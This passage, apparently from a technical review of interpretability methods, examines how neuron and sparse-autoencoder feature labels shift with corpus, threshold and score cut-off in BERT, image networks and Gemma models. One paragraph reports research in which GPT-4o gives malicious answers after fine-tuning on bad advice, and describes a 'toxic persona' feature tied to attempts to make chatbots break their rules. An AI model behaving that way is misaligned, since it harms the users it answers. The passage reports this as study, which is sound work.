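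This casts further doubt on the label "song titles" for neuron 221. Its top Quora questions ask about songs and contain titles inside several sets of quotation marks, and very similar questions top many other lists. They may have come first because they are unusual, not because the neuron has anything to do with music. However, unusual sentences cannot fully explain the illusion, which remained when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the most unusual 1% and then 10% of questions. A labeller can easily check for this problem by counting how many other units have the same top examples.

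The last proposed cause is the annotators themselves. In 15 of the 29 random sets, at least one annotator saw a pattern. The six annotators' averages ranged from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per direction, so a label based on one person's reading of ten sentences depends partly on the reader.

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which BERT's vectors could represent a concept such as mathematics:

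- A global concept has a direction along which sentences about it become more and more common, wherever one starts.
- A dataset-level concept has such a direction only within the region where one dataset's sentences lie.
- A local concept has no direction. Sentences about it form a cluster, but moving any particular way does not make them steadily more common.

Only a global concept justifies a label meant to apply to all text. A label for a dataset-level concept is correct as long as it names the corpus. If a top-ten list merely contains part of a cluster, the list's theme describes the cluster and is not a valid label for the neuron.

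To look for global concepts without human readers, the researchers divided a corpus into five equal groups of sentences for each neuron, from lowest activation to highest, and counted how often a given token occurred in each group. They called a neuron-token pair monotonic if the count rose at every step or fell at every step. For example, "quick" became steadily rarer in the Quora corpus as the activation of neuron 275 increased. They tested the 915 tokens that occurred at least 100 times in every corpus, which gives about 703,000 pairs.

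| Corpora in which the pair is monotonic | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| One given corpus | 22.7% to 29.6% |
| Two given corpora | 7.4% to 10.9% |
| Three given corpora | 3.0% to 4.2% |
| All four | 1.9% |

Five different counts can be ordered in 5! = 120 ways, two of them monotonic, so chance would make 2/120, or 1.7%, of pairs monotonic in one corpus. The observed rates are more than ten times as high, so neurons are clearly related to the words in a corpus.

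The figure of 1.9% for all four corpora looks close to this chance level, but 1.7% applies to a single corpus. A fairer comparison takes the observed rates for each corpus and asks how often the four would agree if they had nothing to do with each other. The shares of pairs with rising counts are 13.4%, 11.3%, 14.7% and 13.9%, so about 0.03% of pairs would rise in all four:

0.134 × 0.113 × 0.147 × 0.139 ≈ 0.0003

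The expected share for falling counts is about the same, which makes 0.06% in total. In fact, 0.8% of pairs rise in all four corpora and 0.8% fall in all four, about 25 times as many as expected. These roughly 11,000 pairs are good evidence that BERT has some global directions.

However, only 6% to 8% of the pairs that are monotonic in one corpus are monotonic in all four. The true share is probably higher, because a pair counts as monotonic only if it goes 16 steps without a reversal, and random variation in the counts of a rare token can easily cause one.

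The tokens that passed most often were also unlike the labels people use. The quotation mark was monotonic for 125 neurons, "can" for 120 and "is" for 99. Of the 20 tokens that passed most often, only "god" was a noun. Common words pass this test more easily because their counts vary less, so the test may have missed global directions for topics. But the global directions it did find mostly concern grammar and punctuation, whereas the annotators mostly named topics.

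A top-ten list can miss a global concept that a neuron encodes, as well as suggest a theme that it doesn't. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine a direction that combines ten global concepts, in a corpus where each sentence is about only one of them. The top ten sentences could then include one for each concept, and a reader would see no pattern.

### Several meanings, or none that people can name

The three themes of neuron 221 have two possible explanations. The neuron may have several meanings and respond to questions about songs, to dated events and to people handling objects in any corpus, which would make each label correct but incomplete. Or it may have no meaning that people can name. Its activation would then describe a sentence only in combination with many other numbers, and each theme would come from the sentences that happen to lie at the edge of a corpus.

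Testing the themes on other corpora could distinguish these interpretations. If the neuron has several meanings, Wikipedia sentences about the meaning of songs should activate it more than other Wikipedia sentences do, and sentences in novels that open with a date should activate it more than other sentences in novels do. If it has none, the themes should lose their effect outside the corpus where they appeared. Bolukbasi and colleagues do not report this test for neuron 221. Their results for random directions favour the second interpretation, since there is no reason why an arbitrary mixture of neurons should have three distinct meanings. Still, this argument is about neurons in general, and some individual neurons may have several meanings.

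Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, approached the question without a corpus. For each of 924 neurons from all 12 layers, they started with a random input vector and adjusted it step by step to maximize the neuron's activation. They then compared the resulting vector with every word in BERT's vocabulary. The artificial inputs reached an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.3 for the best real word for each neuron.

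The artificial inputs did not resemble words either. Their cosine similarity to the closest word averaged 0.12. For comparison, "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit". For one neuron in the last layer, the closest words included "castile" and "browser". The inputs came close to recognisable words only when Baeumel and colleagues optimised them for 250 to 450 neurons together.

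They conclude that single neurons do not generally stand for words. That seems right, but the 3% figure is weaker evidence than it appears. BERT never receives such artificial vectors in normal use, and an unrestricted search can find meaningless inputs that produce extreme activations in many networks. The experiment also used one-word inputs, so it could not detect a neuron that responds to a type of sentence.

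The 2021 study mainly covers the last layer. The researchers looked only informally at layers 2 and 7, where they believe the illusion also occurs. The study uses one vector to represent each whole sentence, so the results may not apply to the activations of individual tokens. Ten sentences are less than 0.02% of even the smallest corpus, and they reveal little about how a neuron responds to the rest. The study shows that a convincing theme in one corpus can be misleading, but it does not reliably estimate how often this happens in BERT, let alone in other networks.

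### Labels of sparse autoencoder features

Researchers who study large language models now often label sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. Because there are so many features, they usually have another language model write each label from the top-activating examples. Neuronpedia, a public directory, publishes many of these labels. Sparse autoencoders are supposed to separate concepts that neurons mix, so feature labels might depend less on the corpus.

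Few studies directly test how the choice of corpus changes a unit's label, and most of the evidence comes from work with other aims. No one seems to have repeated the BERT experiment on sparse autoencoder features with several corpora, random sets for comparison, and readers who don't know which sets are random.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues come closest to comparing corpora in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They studied why OpenAI's GPT-4o gives malicious answers on many subjects after fine-tuning on bad advice about one, such as car maintenance. They selected the ten features, out of 2.1 million, that controlled this behaviour most strongly. They then read these features' top examples in ordinary web text and in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

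| Label | Top examples in web text | Top examples in conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | quotes from morally questionable characters | attempts to make the chatbot break its rules, and passages that users called offensive |
| Sarcastic advice | long, sarcastic descriptions of bad advice | sarcastic prompts, and answers to requests for sarcasm |
| Sarcasm/satire | descriptions of sarcastic or satirical speech | instructions to be sarcastic, and the answers |
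| Sarcasm in fiction | sarcastic remarks by characters in stories | sarcastic prompts, and role-played answers |

The examples change with the corpus but remain related, unlike those of neuron 221. But someone who saw only the web text might label the first feature "quotes from villains" and would not expect it to respond to attempts to break a chatbot's rules. The label "sarcasm in fiction" also fits the web text better than the conversations.

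Wang and colleagues supported the label "toxic persona" with more than examples. The feature's activation distinguished prompts that assign the chatbot a rule-breaking character from harmless prompts (AUC 0.96) and from other attempts to break the rules (AUC 0.93). When they artificially increased the activation, GPT-4o answered like a comically evil character. This is good evidence that one label can cover both corpora. However, the researchers chose these ten features because they controlled a particular behaviour, so the results are weak evidence about the others. They also changed the network along with the corpus, using the original GPT-4o for web text and the chat-trained version for conversations.

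A stricter test changes only the form of a text and keeps its meaning the same. Karne (2026) did this in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* with 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian is useful because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a computer can convert one into the other without losing information.

Karne selected features of Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, that were active on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version of it. He chose only features whose Neuronpedia labels described content, such as "diseases and conditions", rather than language or form. If such a label holds in general, the feature should be active on every version of the sentence. The table shows how often features were inactive on a version.

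| Layer | English, reworded | Russian | Serbian, Latin alphabet | Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features failed to activate on Serbian about four times as often as on reworded English. One feature labeled "Olympic athletes" was active on three versions of a sentence about a Polish skier but not on the Serbian Cyrillic version. The pattern matches how common each language probably is in the training data. English accounts for 40% to 45% of web pages in a large public collection, and Serbian for less than 0.3%.

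The gap between English and Serbian is partly a result of how Karne selected features. Karne chose features that were active on both an English and a Russian version of the same sentence, which favors those languages, and so describes the Serbian gap as an upper limit. This selection does not bias the comparison between the two Serbian alphabets, because it used neither Serbian version. Karne also recorded activations only at the last token, so a feature that responded only earlier in the sentence counted as a miss.

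The experiment tests whether an existing label holds on other text, not whether Serbian examples would have led to a different label. Someone who reads the label "Olympic athletes" should still not assume that the feature responds to Olympic athletes in every language.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) used only English text and varied the kind of question. They searched for features of Gemma 2, an earlier Google model, that showed whether the model could answer a question from the information provided. On SQuAD, a dataset of passages and questions, the best features were right about 80% of the time. The same features gave mixed results on four other datasets. Several worked well on equations with known or unknown variables and a few on questions about celebrities, but they did poorly on a set of yes-or-no questions. Other features worked on the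 datasets where these failed, but the search on SQuAD did not find them.

"Answerable question" would have been too broad a label for the best SQuAD feature, which represents what Bolukbasi and colleagues would call a dataset-level concept. Sparse autoencoders may not be the cause, because Heindrich and colleagues found that ordinary classifiers trained on all of the layer's activations also transferred unevenly. *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) similarly found that some features distinguished AI-written from human text in many domains, while others did so only in certain domains or for certain AI models.

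Labels can also fail on new text written to fit them. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia labels as web development instructions. Texts written from this label did not activate the feature, but texts about the programming language Dart did. Another feature was labelled "third-person singular verbs", although it responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Both labels are plausible generalisations from a narrow set of examples. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) lists eight features whose labels scored above 0.9 on a standard test, but which did not respond to any of the newly generated texts similar to their top examples. For three of these features, the generated texts may be at fault because they began with the words meant to activate the feature.

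Conversely, a feature can respond to something missing from its published examples. *From Input to Output* (2026) tested words one at a time in short, fixed sentence templates. It found that one feature responded to words for location in several languages, including Italian, Arabic and Thai, a pattern that did not appear in the feature's examples on Neuronpedia. Such words may still occur in the underlying corpus, because Neuronpedia shows only a small selection of examples. A label based on them can therefore be too narrow even if the corpus is broad.

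The corpus also determines whether a feature gets a label at all. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran 10 million tokens of web text from RedPajama-v2 through Gemma 2 9B in passages of 256 tokens. Of the 131,000 features in the sparse autoencoder, 15% were never active. With the Pile, which is more varied and closer to the autoencoder's training data, only 1% were never active. Longer passages reduced the share on RedPajama-v2 to 5%. A feature may therefore lack a label only because the corpus lacks text that activates it.

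Paulo and colleagues found that, for features that were active, label quality hardly depended on whether the examples came from the autoencoder's own training corpus. This is reassuring for people who cannot obtain that corpus, but the scores are averages over about 500 features, which can hide changes in individual labels. For example, a feature could be labeled "quotes from villains" on one corpus and "attempts to break a chatbot's rules" on another, and each label could score well on the corpus it came from.

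The corpus used to train a sparse autoencoder is a separate choice, and it affects the features themselves. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found that training only on medical text produced features closer to clinical concepts. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* reports that an autoencoder trained on web text failed to isolate a chatbot's tendency to refuse requests.

Some researchers try to avoid the illusion by using a varied corpus from the start. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) took its examples from the Pile, which combines 22 smaller datasets, and counted how many of these each neuron's top examples came from. Every neuron's top examples came from at least two. This simple count can expose a label that rests on a single source, but two out of 22 is a weak standard. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its highest activations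 in only one kind of text.

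## Setting the activation threshold

Once the images or text are fixed, a labeller has to decide which activations count as strong. In network dissection, lowering the activation threshold enlarges the activation mask, which then fits larger concepts better. Changing the threshold can therefore change the label even when the network, images and annotations stay the same.

### How a larger mask favours larger concepts

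The earlier example of rare dogs in ADE20k relied on an upper limit on IoU. If the mask covers a share q of all pixels and a concept covers a share p, the IoU cannot exceed the smaller share divided by the larger. This limit equals 1 only when p equals q, so every threshold favours concepts with about the same total area as the mask. A concept must cover a share of pixels between 0.04q and 25q to reach the acceptance cut-off of 0.04.

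| Share of pixels in the mask | Smallest concept that can pass | Largest concept that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 0.01% | 6.25% |
| 0.5% | 0.02% | 12.5% |
| 1% | 0.04% | 25% |
| 5% | 0.2% | any size |
| 50% | 2% | any size |

The threshold can change a unit's label, as in this invented example. A dataset has 1,000,000 pixels, of which lamps cover 4,000 and walls cover 100,000. The same unit is scored at two thresholds.

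| Threshold | Pixels in the mask | Concept | Overlap | Combined area | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.5% | 5,000 | lamp | 1,500 | 7,500 | 0.20 |
| Top 0.5% | 5,000 | wall | 3,000 | 102,000 | 0.03 |
| Top 5% | 50,000 | lamp | 3,200 | 50,800 | 0.06 |
| Top 5% | 50,000 | wall | 35,000 | 115,000 | 0.30 |

The unit's label is "lamp" when the mask contains the top 0.5% of activations and "wall" when it contains the top 5%. The unit still picks out lamps at the looser threshold, where the mask contains 80% of all lamp pixels, up from 38%. Lamps are also 16 times as common inside that mask as in the whole dataset, while walls are only 7 times as common. But the mask is more than twelve times as large as all the lamps together, so "lamp" cannot score above 0.08. At the tighter threshold, "wall" cannot score above 0.05 because the walls together are about 20 times as large as the mask.

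Both labels are defensible. "Wall" describes most of the places where the unit is at least moderately active, while "lamp" describes what distinguishes the unit. IoU combines these two criteria, and the threshold largely determines which one the label reflects.

### Threshold sweeps on real units

Zhou and colleagues saw the same effect in the longer journal version of the 2017 network dissection paper. They varied the share of activations above the threshold from 0.25% to 4% for the conv5 units of an AlexNet trained on scenes. At looser thresholds, more units got colour and texture labels. When the share was below 0.5%, fewer objects appeared among the labels. One unit matched paintings at the usual threshold and another matched horses, but at loose thresholds both best matched the colour brown.

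Zhou and colleagues say they chose the tight threshold to reveal the specific concepts a unit responds to. That aim is sensible, but it means they chose the threshold partly for the kind of label it produces. A count of object detectors at 0.5% is therefore not independent evidence that units mostly detect objects.

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) tested a wider set of activation ranges in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*. They used the top 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of activations in turn to label 100 randomly chosen units with logical formulas of up to three concepts, such as "black or blue or grey", and sorted the concepts into categories. As the range widened, colours became more common in the labels and objects less common. When they repeated the test with ranges that started from the weakest activations above zero, they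 got a different mix of categories.

They conclude that units recognise different concepts at different levels of activation. A wider activation range also produces a larger mask, but they give two reasons why mask size alone should not explain the change in labels. First, a larger mask also overlaps more with small concepts, whose IoU they expect to approach 1 faster than that of large concepts, so the mix of labels should stay about the same. Second, colours and objects moved in opposite directions even though their average areas are similar.

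Once a growing mask contains all of a concept, the IoU is p/q, where p is the share of pixels in the concept and q is the share in the mask. Growing the mask further therefore lowers the IoU. For lamps that cover 0.4% of the pixels, it falls to 0.004 when the mask covers everything, contrary to the expectation that it approaches 1 for small concepts. The share of lamp pixels inside the mask does approach 1, but that is a different measure.

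Comparing areas has a similar weakness, because the ceiling depends on a concept's share of the whole dataset. A colour and an object may fill similar areas in the images where they occur, but in Broden, the source of the annotations, the average colour appears in about 120 times as many images as the average object.

The number of concepts in each Broden category gives a rough estimate of the share of pixels its average concept covers. With 11 colour names, the average colour covers about 9% of the pixels. If every image shows one of 468 scenes, the average scene covers about 0.21%. If every pixel belongs to at most one of 584 objects, the average object covers at most about 0.17%.

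| Kind of concept | Average share of pixels | IoU ceiling, top 0.5% | IoU ceiling, top 5% | IoU ceiling, top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 9.1% | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Scene | 0.21% | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| Object | at most 0.17% | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.003 |

These averages hide very common objects such as walls and sky, and a formula joined by "or" can cover more than any single concept in it. Even so, objects have a much higher ceiling than colours at the top 0.5% and a much lower one at the top 5%. Mask size is therefore enough to explain why colours gain and objects lose. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), a later thesis on the same work, gives a slightly different account in which scenes lose as the top range widens, and mask size would also explain that.

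The sweep from the bottom is better evidence for La Rosa and colleagues' view. They compared high and low ranges of equal size, which have the same ceilings, and still found different categories, so strong and weak activations do fall on different parts of the images. But this would also be true of a unit that detects only horses. Its strongest activations would lie on horses and its weakest on their surroundings, such as grass and fences. La Rosa and colleagues observed this pattern in many units, with weaker activations around the edges of the objects that the stronger ones covered.

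The results of both sweeps include the mix of labels across a layer and a few examples, but not the number of individual units whose label changed. The share of labels that would stay the same if the threshold changed from 0.5% to, say, 1% is therefore unknown.

### A separate label for each range of activations

La Rosa and colleagues use k-means clustering to group each unit's non-zero activations into five clusters by strength, and they label every cluster instead of looking for one correct threshold. They chose clustering because cutting at fixed percentiles can split the activations for one concept between two ranges, so that neither range matches the concept well.

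In La Rosa and colleagues' scene classifier, unit 368 has labels with little in common in different activation ranges, including windmill, closet and amusement park. A single threshold can hide this variation. Unit 455's labels are more closely related, describing streets in increasingly specific settings as the activation rises. The researchers inspected 128 units by hand and judged that about 85% had unrelated labels in different ranges, although they warn that this judgement is subjective.

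However, many labels for weak activations mean very little. In the lowest cluster, 93% of units got what La Rosa and colleagues call default labels, mostly combinations of colours and very common things such as sky. The figure was 37% in the next cluster and close to zero in the three strongest. They also ran the method on untrained networks and got default labels in every cluster.

A short calculation explains why. If the mask has nothing to do with a concept, the expected overlap is the product pq, and the IoU is about

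pq / (p + q − pq)

For any mask size q, the score expected by chance rises with concept size p, so the largest available concept becomes the label. If the mask is a random half of all pixels, an average colour scores 0.08 and three average colours joined by "or" score 0.21. Both scores pass the usual cut-off of 0.04, even though the unit is unrelated to either concept.

This also makes scores from different ranges hard to compare. In La Rosa and colleagues' main experiment, the average IoU was 0.27 for the weakest cluster and 0.09 for the strongest, even though the weakest had the least informative labels. Interpreting a high IoU therefore requires knowing how large the mask was.

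Clusters describe a unit more fully than one threshold does, and removing weak activations often changes the network's output, so they matter too. But using clusters produces five labels per unit and requires choosing the number of clusters. With 10 or 15 clusters, fewer than 30% of the labels were new, and the rest had already appeared with fewer clusters. La Rosa and Gilpin kept the five ranges in their 2025 work on open vocabularies.

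### A quantile is relative to the dataset

A quantile threshold selects the same fraction of a unit's activations in any dataset, however weak they are. Suppose a unit detects buses. On street photographs its activations reach 20, and the top 0.5% begin at 8.0. On close-up photographs of skin its activations never exceed 1.2, and the top 0.5% begin at 0.9. Network dissection still looks for the concept that best matches the mask from the skin photographs. If the weak activations follow dark patches, the unit may get the label "black" with a fairly high IoU. A reader can't tell from the label and the IoU that the unit hardly responded to any of the skin photographs.

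An absolute threshold instead fixes the activation value and lets the share of active inputs vary. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) took labelled neurons from a scene classifier, set thresholds at fixed fractions of each neuron's highest recorded activation, and counted how many images without the labelled concept activated the neuron above each threshold. The images came from a Google search and from ADE20k.

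| Neuron's label | Threshold, as a share of the highest activation | Other Google images above it | Other ADE20k images above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| building and dome | 20% | 45.1% | 5.9% |
| buffet | 20% | 12.4% | 25.8% |
| crosswalk | 20% | 6.8% | 16.4% |
| central reservation | 40% | 19.7% | 14.9% |

With the same threshold, the "building and dome" neuron was active on almost half of the unrelated Google images but only one in 17 of the unrelated ADE20k images. A quantile threshold would have hidden this difference because it would have been lower on ADE20k.

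An absolute value can warn a user that a dataset barely activates a unit. It is impractical as the only rule because units differ in scale, so a high value for one may be low for another. Quantiles solve that problem, which is probably why people so readily reuse them on new datasets. *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* (2021) applied the top 0.5% and the 0.04 cut-off unchanged to chest X-rays with eight marked diseases. Its main purpose was to compare the number of detectors in different networks, so the individual labels mattered less.

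As a compromise, *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) starts from the images that activate a unit most strongly but also considers the ratio of each activation to the unit's median. If even the top activations are close to the median, the unit has no clear preference among these images. In the invented example, if the median were 0.3 on both datasets, the top 0.5% would begin at 27 times the median on street photographs and three times on skin.

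The study also reports that the exact ratio hardly matters. For the output units of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, one measure of label quality stayed between 0.781 and 0.799 as the minimum ratio varied from 4 to 12. This is reassuring for people who use that method, but it is weak evidence about network dissection. The ratio only removes weak candidates from a list of images that already ranked near the top, so the most typical images remained at every setting. Output units are also easy cases because they tend to have one clear meaning.

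### The thresholds in the network dissection papers

The network dissection group itself used three different rules in three years of papers and gave a reason for only some of them.

| Work | Networks | Activation threshold | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bau and colleagues, 2017 | image classifiers | top 0.5% for each unit | to reveal specific concepts (in the journal version) |
| Bau and colleagues, 2018 | image generators | tuned for each unit and concept | to be as informative as possible |
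| Bau and colleagues, 2020 | both | top 1% for each unit | none in the main text |

The tuned threshold comes from Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, who labelled units of generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce images instead of classifying them. For each pair of a unit and a concept, they chose the threshold t with the highest information quality ratio:

t = argmax I(M, L) / H(M, L)

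Here M indicates whether a pixel lies in the mask at threshold t, and L indicates whether it carries the concept. The mutual information I measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and the joint entropy H measures the total uncertainty about both. The ratio I/H is 0 if M and L are independent and 1 if each determines the other. Bau and colleagues tuned the threshold on validation images separate from those used to compute the final IoU.

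Tuning the threshold for each concept removes the disadvantage that a single mask size creates for concepts of other sizes. In the lamp and wall example, the ratio for "lamp" is higher at the top 0.5% (0.11) than at the top 5% (0.04), so "lamp" keeps the tight threshold. The ratio for "wall" is higher at the top 5% (0.12) than at the top 0.5% (0.01), so "wall" gets the loose one. At these thresholds, the IoU is 0.20 for "lamp" and 0.30 for "wall", so the label is "wall". Tuning is fairer to large concepts than using the top 0.5% for every concept, so it can replace a specific label with a general one.

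Tuning the threshold for each concept also leaves the unit without a single definition of "active", since the mask differs from concept to concept, and it tends to raise IoU scores. *GAN Dissection* reports an IoU of 0.34 for a unit that matches tables and 0.29 for one that matches sofas, well above most scores from classifiers. The tuning and the difference in networks may each explain part of the gap, so these figures are not comparable with scores from a threshold fixed at the top 0.5% of activations.

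In 2020, Bau and colleagues returned to a fixed quantile and used it for a GAN as well as a classifier. The mask was twice as large as in 2017 and the acceptance cut-off was the same, so the minimum and maximum concept sizes both doubled. A concept that covers 20% of the pixels could therefore become a label in 2020 but not in 2017. The two papers also used different images and concepts, so comparing them cannot show how many labels changed because of the threshold.

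### Counting any activation above zero

Many networks set negative activations to zero, so a unit can be counted as active whenever its output is above zero. This rule doesn't require choosing a quantile, and a unit whose output never exceeds zero on a dataset gets no mask.

An activation threshold of zero is usually too low for ordinary units in image networks. In *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, the neuron labelled "central reservation" was above zero on 96% of the Google images that showed one, but also on 85% of those that did not. Only 2.9% of the images without one exceeded a threshold of 60% of the neuron's highest activation. The default labels for the weakest activations in La Rosa and colleagues' clusters also indicate that zero is too low. In networks that keep negative activations, zero is also an arbitrary cut-off. La Rosa and colleagues tested one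 such network, a DenseNet161, and found default labels for 95% of units in the middle cluster, which held the activations closest to zero.

The rule suits sparse autoencoder features better, because they are inactive most of the time. Karne used it in the comparison of English, Russian and Serbian sentences and checked whether it let in marginal activations. Each feature in that study outputs zero until its input passes a learned level, and at least that level once it does. In layer 31, the median active feature reached 1.67 times its learned level, and only 11.6% of active features were within 10% of theirs. Karne concludes that active features are properly engaged. The figures show that few features barely pass their learned level, but not that a feature's weaker activations fit the same label as its strongest.

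A fixed quantile can fail on features that are rarely active. In the autoencoders that Paulo and colleagues studied, fewer than 60 features are active at once. If there are 131,000 features, the average one is active on less than 0.05% of tokens, so more than 90% of its "top 0.5%" would be zeros. The threshold would then be zero, and the 2017 rule would treat the feature as active everywhere because it counts every position at or above the threshold.

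### Which examples to read for a language-model feature

People who label features by reading examples set a threshold when they choose which examples to read. Taking the k strongest examples sets the threshold by rank, so it becomes stricter as the dataset grows. In the 2014 study of scene networks, workers saw 60 images per unit, which were the top 0.03% of about 200,000. In a set of 20,000 images, 60 would have been the top 0.3%.

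Top examples are easy to collect and usually show the clearest theme. *Circuit Insights* (2025) cites earlier work that found little benefit in reading more than five to ten of them. It compares its own labels with those from MaxAct*, which stores a feature's 1,000 strongest activations and picks 15 at random. This avoids relying on a few extreme or near-identical texts, but all 15 come from the top of the range.

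Many researchers now sample from each quantile of the activation range to cover weaker activations. *DECODE* (2026) takes five examples from each of four activation levels for features of Gemma 2 9B. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the non-zero activations. It also uses separate articles for writing and testing labels.

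Paulo and colleagues had a language model label each feature from 40 short passages, and compared the labels it gave when they chose the passages in different ways. Using the passages that activated the feature most strongly gave concise, specific labels that described those passages accurately but missed much of the feature's other activity. Sampling from each tenth of the activation range sometimes gave labels too broad to be meaningful. Random sampling from a wider set gave labels that covered more of the activity but sometimes described the strongest examples less well.

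Raising the activation threshold can narrow a feature's label. For example, a feature might activate most strongly on the Olympic Games, less on other sports, and least on public events of any kind. Its top examples suggest the label "Olympic Games", while a sample from its whole activation range suggests "events". Someone using the feature to detect the Olympics needs the narrow label and a high threshold, but interpreting an arbitrary activation requires the broad label.

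Even with a fixed rule, a labeller who samples at random gets different examples each time. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters for features of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They repeatedly drew activating examples from the same corpus and scored the labels in four ways. The share of variation in scores that came from lasting differences between features ranged from about zero to 0.35, on a scale where 1 means all of it and values below 0.5 count as poor.

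The average score over all features changed little between draws, so the problem is easy to overlook. But for three of the four scores, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another only about as much as expected by chance. The labels themselves stayed similar, at least as measured by software that compares the meaning of texts, so random draws seem to affect a label's score more than its content.

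The examples given to the language model that writes the label usually have their strongest tokens highlighted, which requires another threshold. *ADAG* (2026) compared two ways of setting it. One uses the k-th highest value in the whole dataset. The other uses the highest percentile that still leaves at least k different pieces of text highlighted. The percentile rule with k = 1 gave the best descriptions, which favours a very strict threshold. *ADAG* highlights tokens by their attribution, a measure of influence within the network, so the result may not hold for activations.

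### Scores that need no threshold

A labeller can also avoid choosing a threshold by using a score computed directly from the activations. A common one is AUROC, the probability that a random input with the concept activates the unit more strongly than a random input without it. Another is Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the activations rise and fall with the presence of the concept.

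Oikarinen and colleagues tested such scores on units whose correct concept they knew, such as the output units of classifiers. They measured how consistently each score ranked correct labels above wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For scores that need a threshold, they set it at the quantile that worked best on a separate 5% of the units.

| Score | Needs an activation threshold | Result |
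|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | no | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | no | 0.87 |
| IoU | yes | 0.81 |
| AUROC | no | 0.76 |
| Spearman correlation | no | 0.09 |

Correlation did better than IoU even though IoU had a tuned threshold. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that reducing activations to "active" and "inactive" discards useful information, and that one quantile rarely suits all units. But two scores that use no threshold did worse than IoU. Spearman correlation compares only the ranks of the inputs, and most inputs neither contain the concept nor activate the unit, so their arbitrary order largely determines the result.

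AUROC, which the paper lists as "inverse AUC", is poor at detecting labels that are too narrow. Suppose a unit is active on exactly the 1% of images that show dogs, and the label "dog" is replaced with a concept that covers a random half of those images. The IoU drops from 1 to 0.5, but the AUROC drops only to 0.9975, because the dog images left out are a tiny part of all the images that now count as lacking the concept. In the paper's tests, removing half of a concept's labels lowered the AUROC noticeably for only 53% of units, compared with 94% for IoU and 99% for correlation.

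Correlation loses its advantage if the labeller computes it on inputs selected by activation, because the selection reintroduces a threshold. To save effort, many studies of language models score a label on a mixture of top-activating and random inputs. When Oikarinen and colleagues did this with 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 random ones, the result for correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.66, and correlation often failed to distinguish a correct concept from one that was too general.

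## Setting the score a label must reach

Network dissection finds a best-matching concept for every unit, however poor the match, so the acceptance cut-off determines which units receive a label. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) calls the usual cut-off of 0.04 "surprisingly low" and criticizes the lack of explanation for it.

### What an IoU of 0.04 means

At an IoU of 0.04, the activation mask and the concept share only 4% of the area they cover together. Let p be the share of the mask that lies on the concept, and r the share of the concept that lies inside the mask. Dividing the combined area by the overlap gives

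1/IoU = 1/p + 1/r − 1

so at the cut-off 1/p and 1/r add up to 26. If the mask and the concept are the same size, p and r are both 1/13, and more than 92% of each lies outside the match. The table shows other ways to reach exactly 0.04 with a mask that covers 0.5% of the pixels. The last column compares p with what a randomly placed mask would achieve.

| Concept's share of pixels | Share of the mask on the concept | Share of the concept in the mask | Times better than chance |
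|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 4% | 100% | 200 |
| 0.05% | 4.2% | 42% | 85 |
| 0.5% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 15 |
| 5% | 42% | 4.2% | 8 |
| 12.5% | 100% | 4% | 8 |

A unit that passes is therefore related to its concept in some way, since its strong activations fall on the concept at least eight times as often as chance would predict. But the relation may be indirect. For example, a unit that responds to road surfaces could also beat chance for "car". And if the concept covers 6% of the pixels or less, most of the mask of a unit that only just passes lies on something else.

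IoU can also understate how well a unit detects a concept. AlexNet's conv5 has only 169 positions per image, so its masks cannot follow outlines closely, and concepts much larger or smaller than the mask cannot reach a high IoU. Zhou and colleagues add that a unit may detect something more specific than any Broden concept, such as the leg of a wooden stool. Such a unit would have a low IoU for "chair" and might not count as a detector. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* reports that even the best example units in the 2017 paper reach an IoU of only about 0.3, so a cut-off near 1 would reject every unit.

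### Recounting the published units

MIT CSAIL, where Bau and colleagues developed network dissection, published a table listing the best concept and its IoU for each of the 256 conv5 units of an AlexNet trained on Places. Anyone can use the table to try another cut-off. MIT CSAIL also published similar tables for two self-supervised networks, which learned from tasks that need no human labels. One learned to predict the sound that accompanies a video frame. The table for the other also covers 256 units.

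| Cut-off | Units that pass: scene network | Sound network | Other self-supervised network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 102 | 48 | 37 |
| 0.05 | 65 to 90 | 26 to 39 | 12 to 26 |
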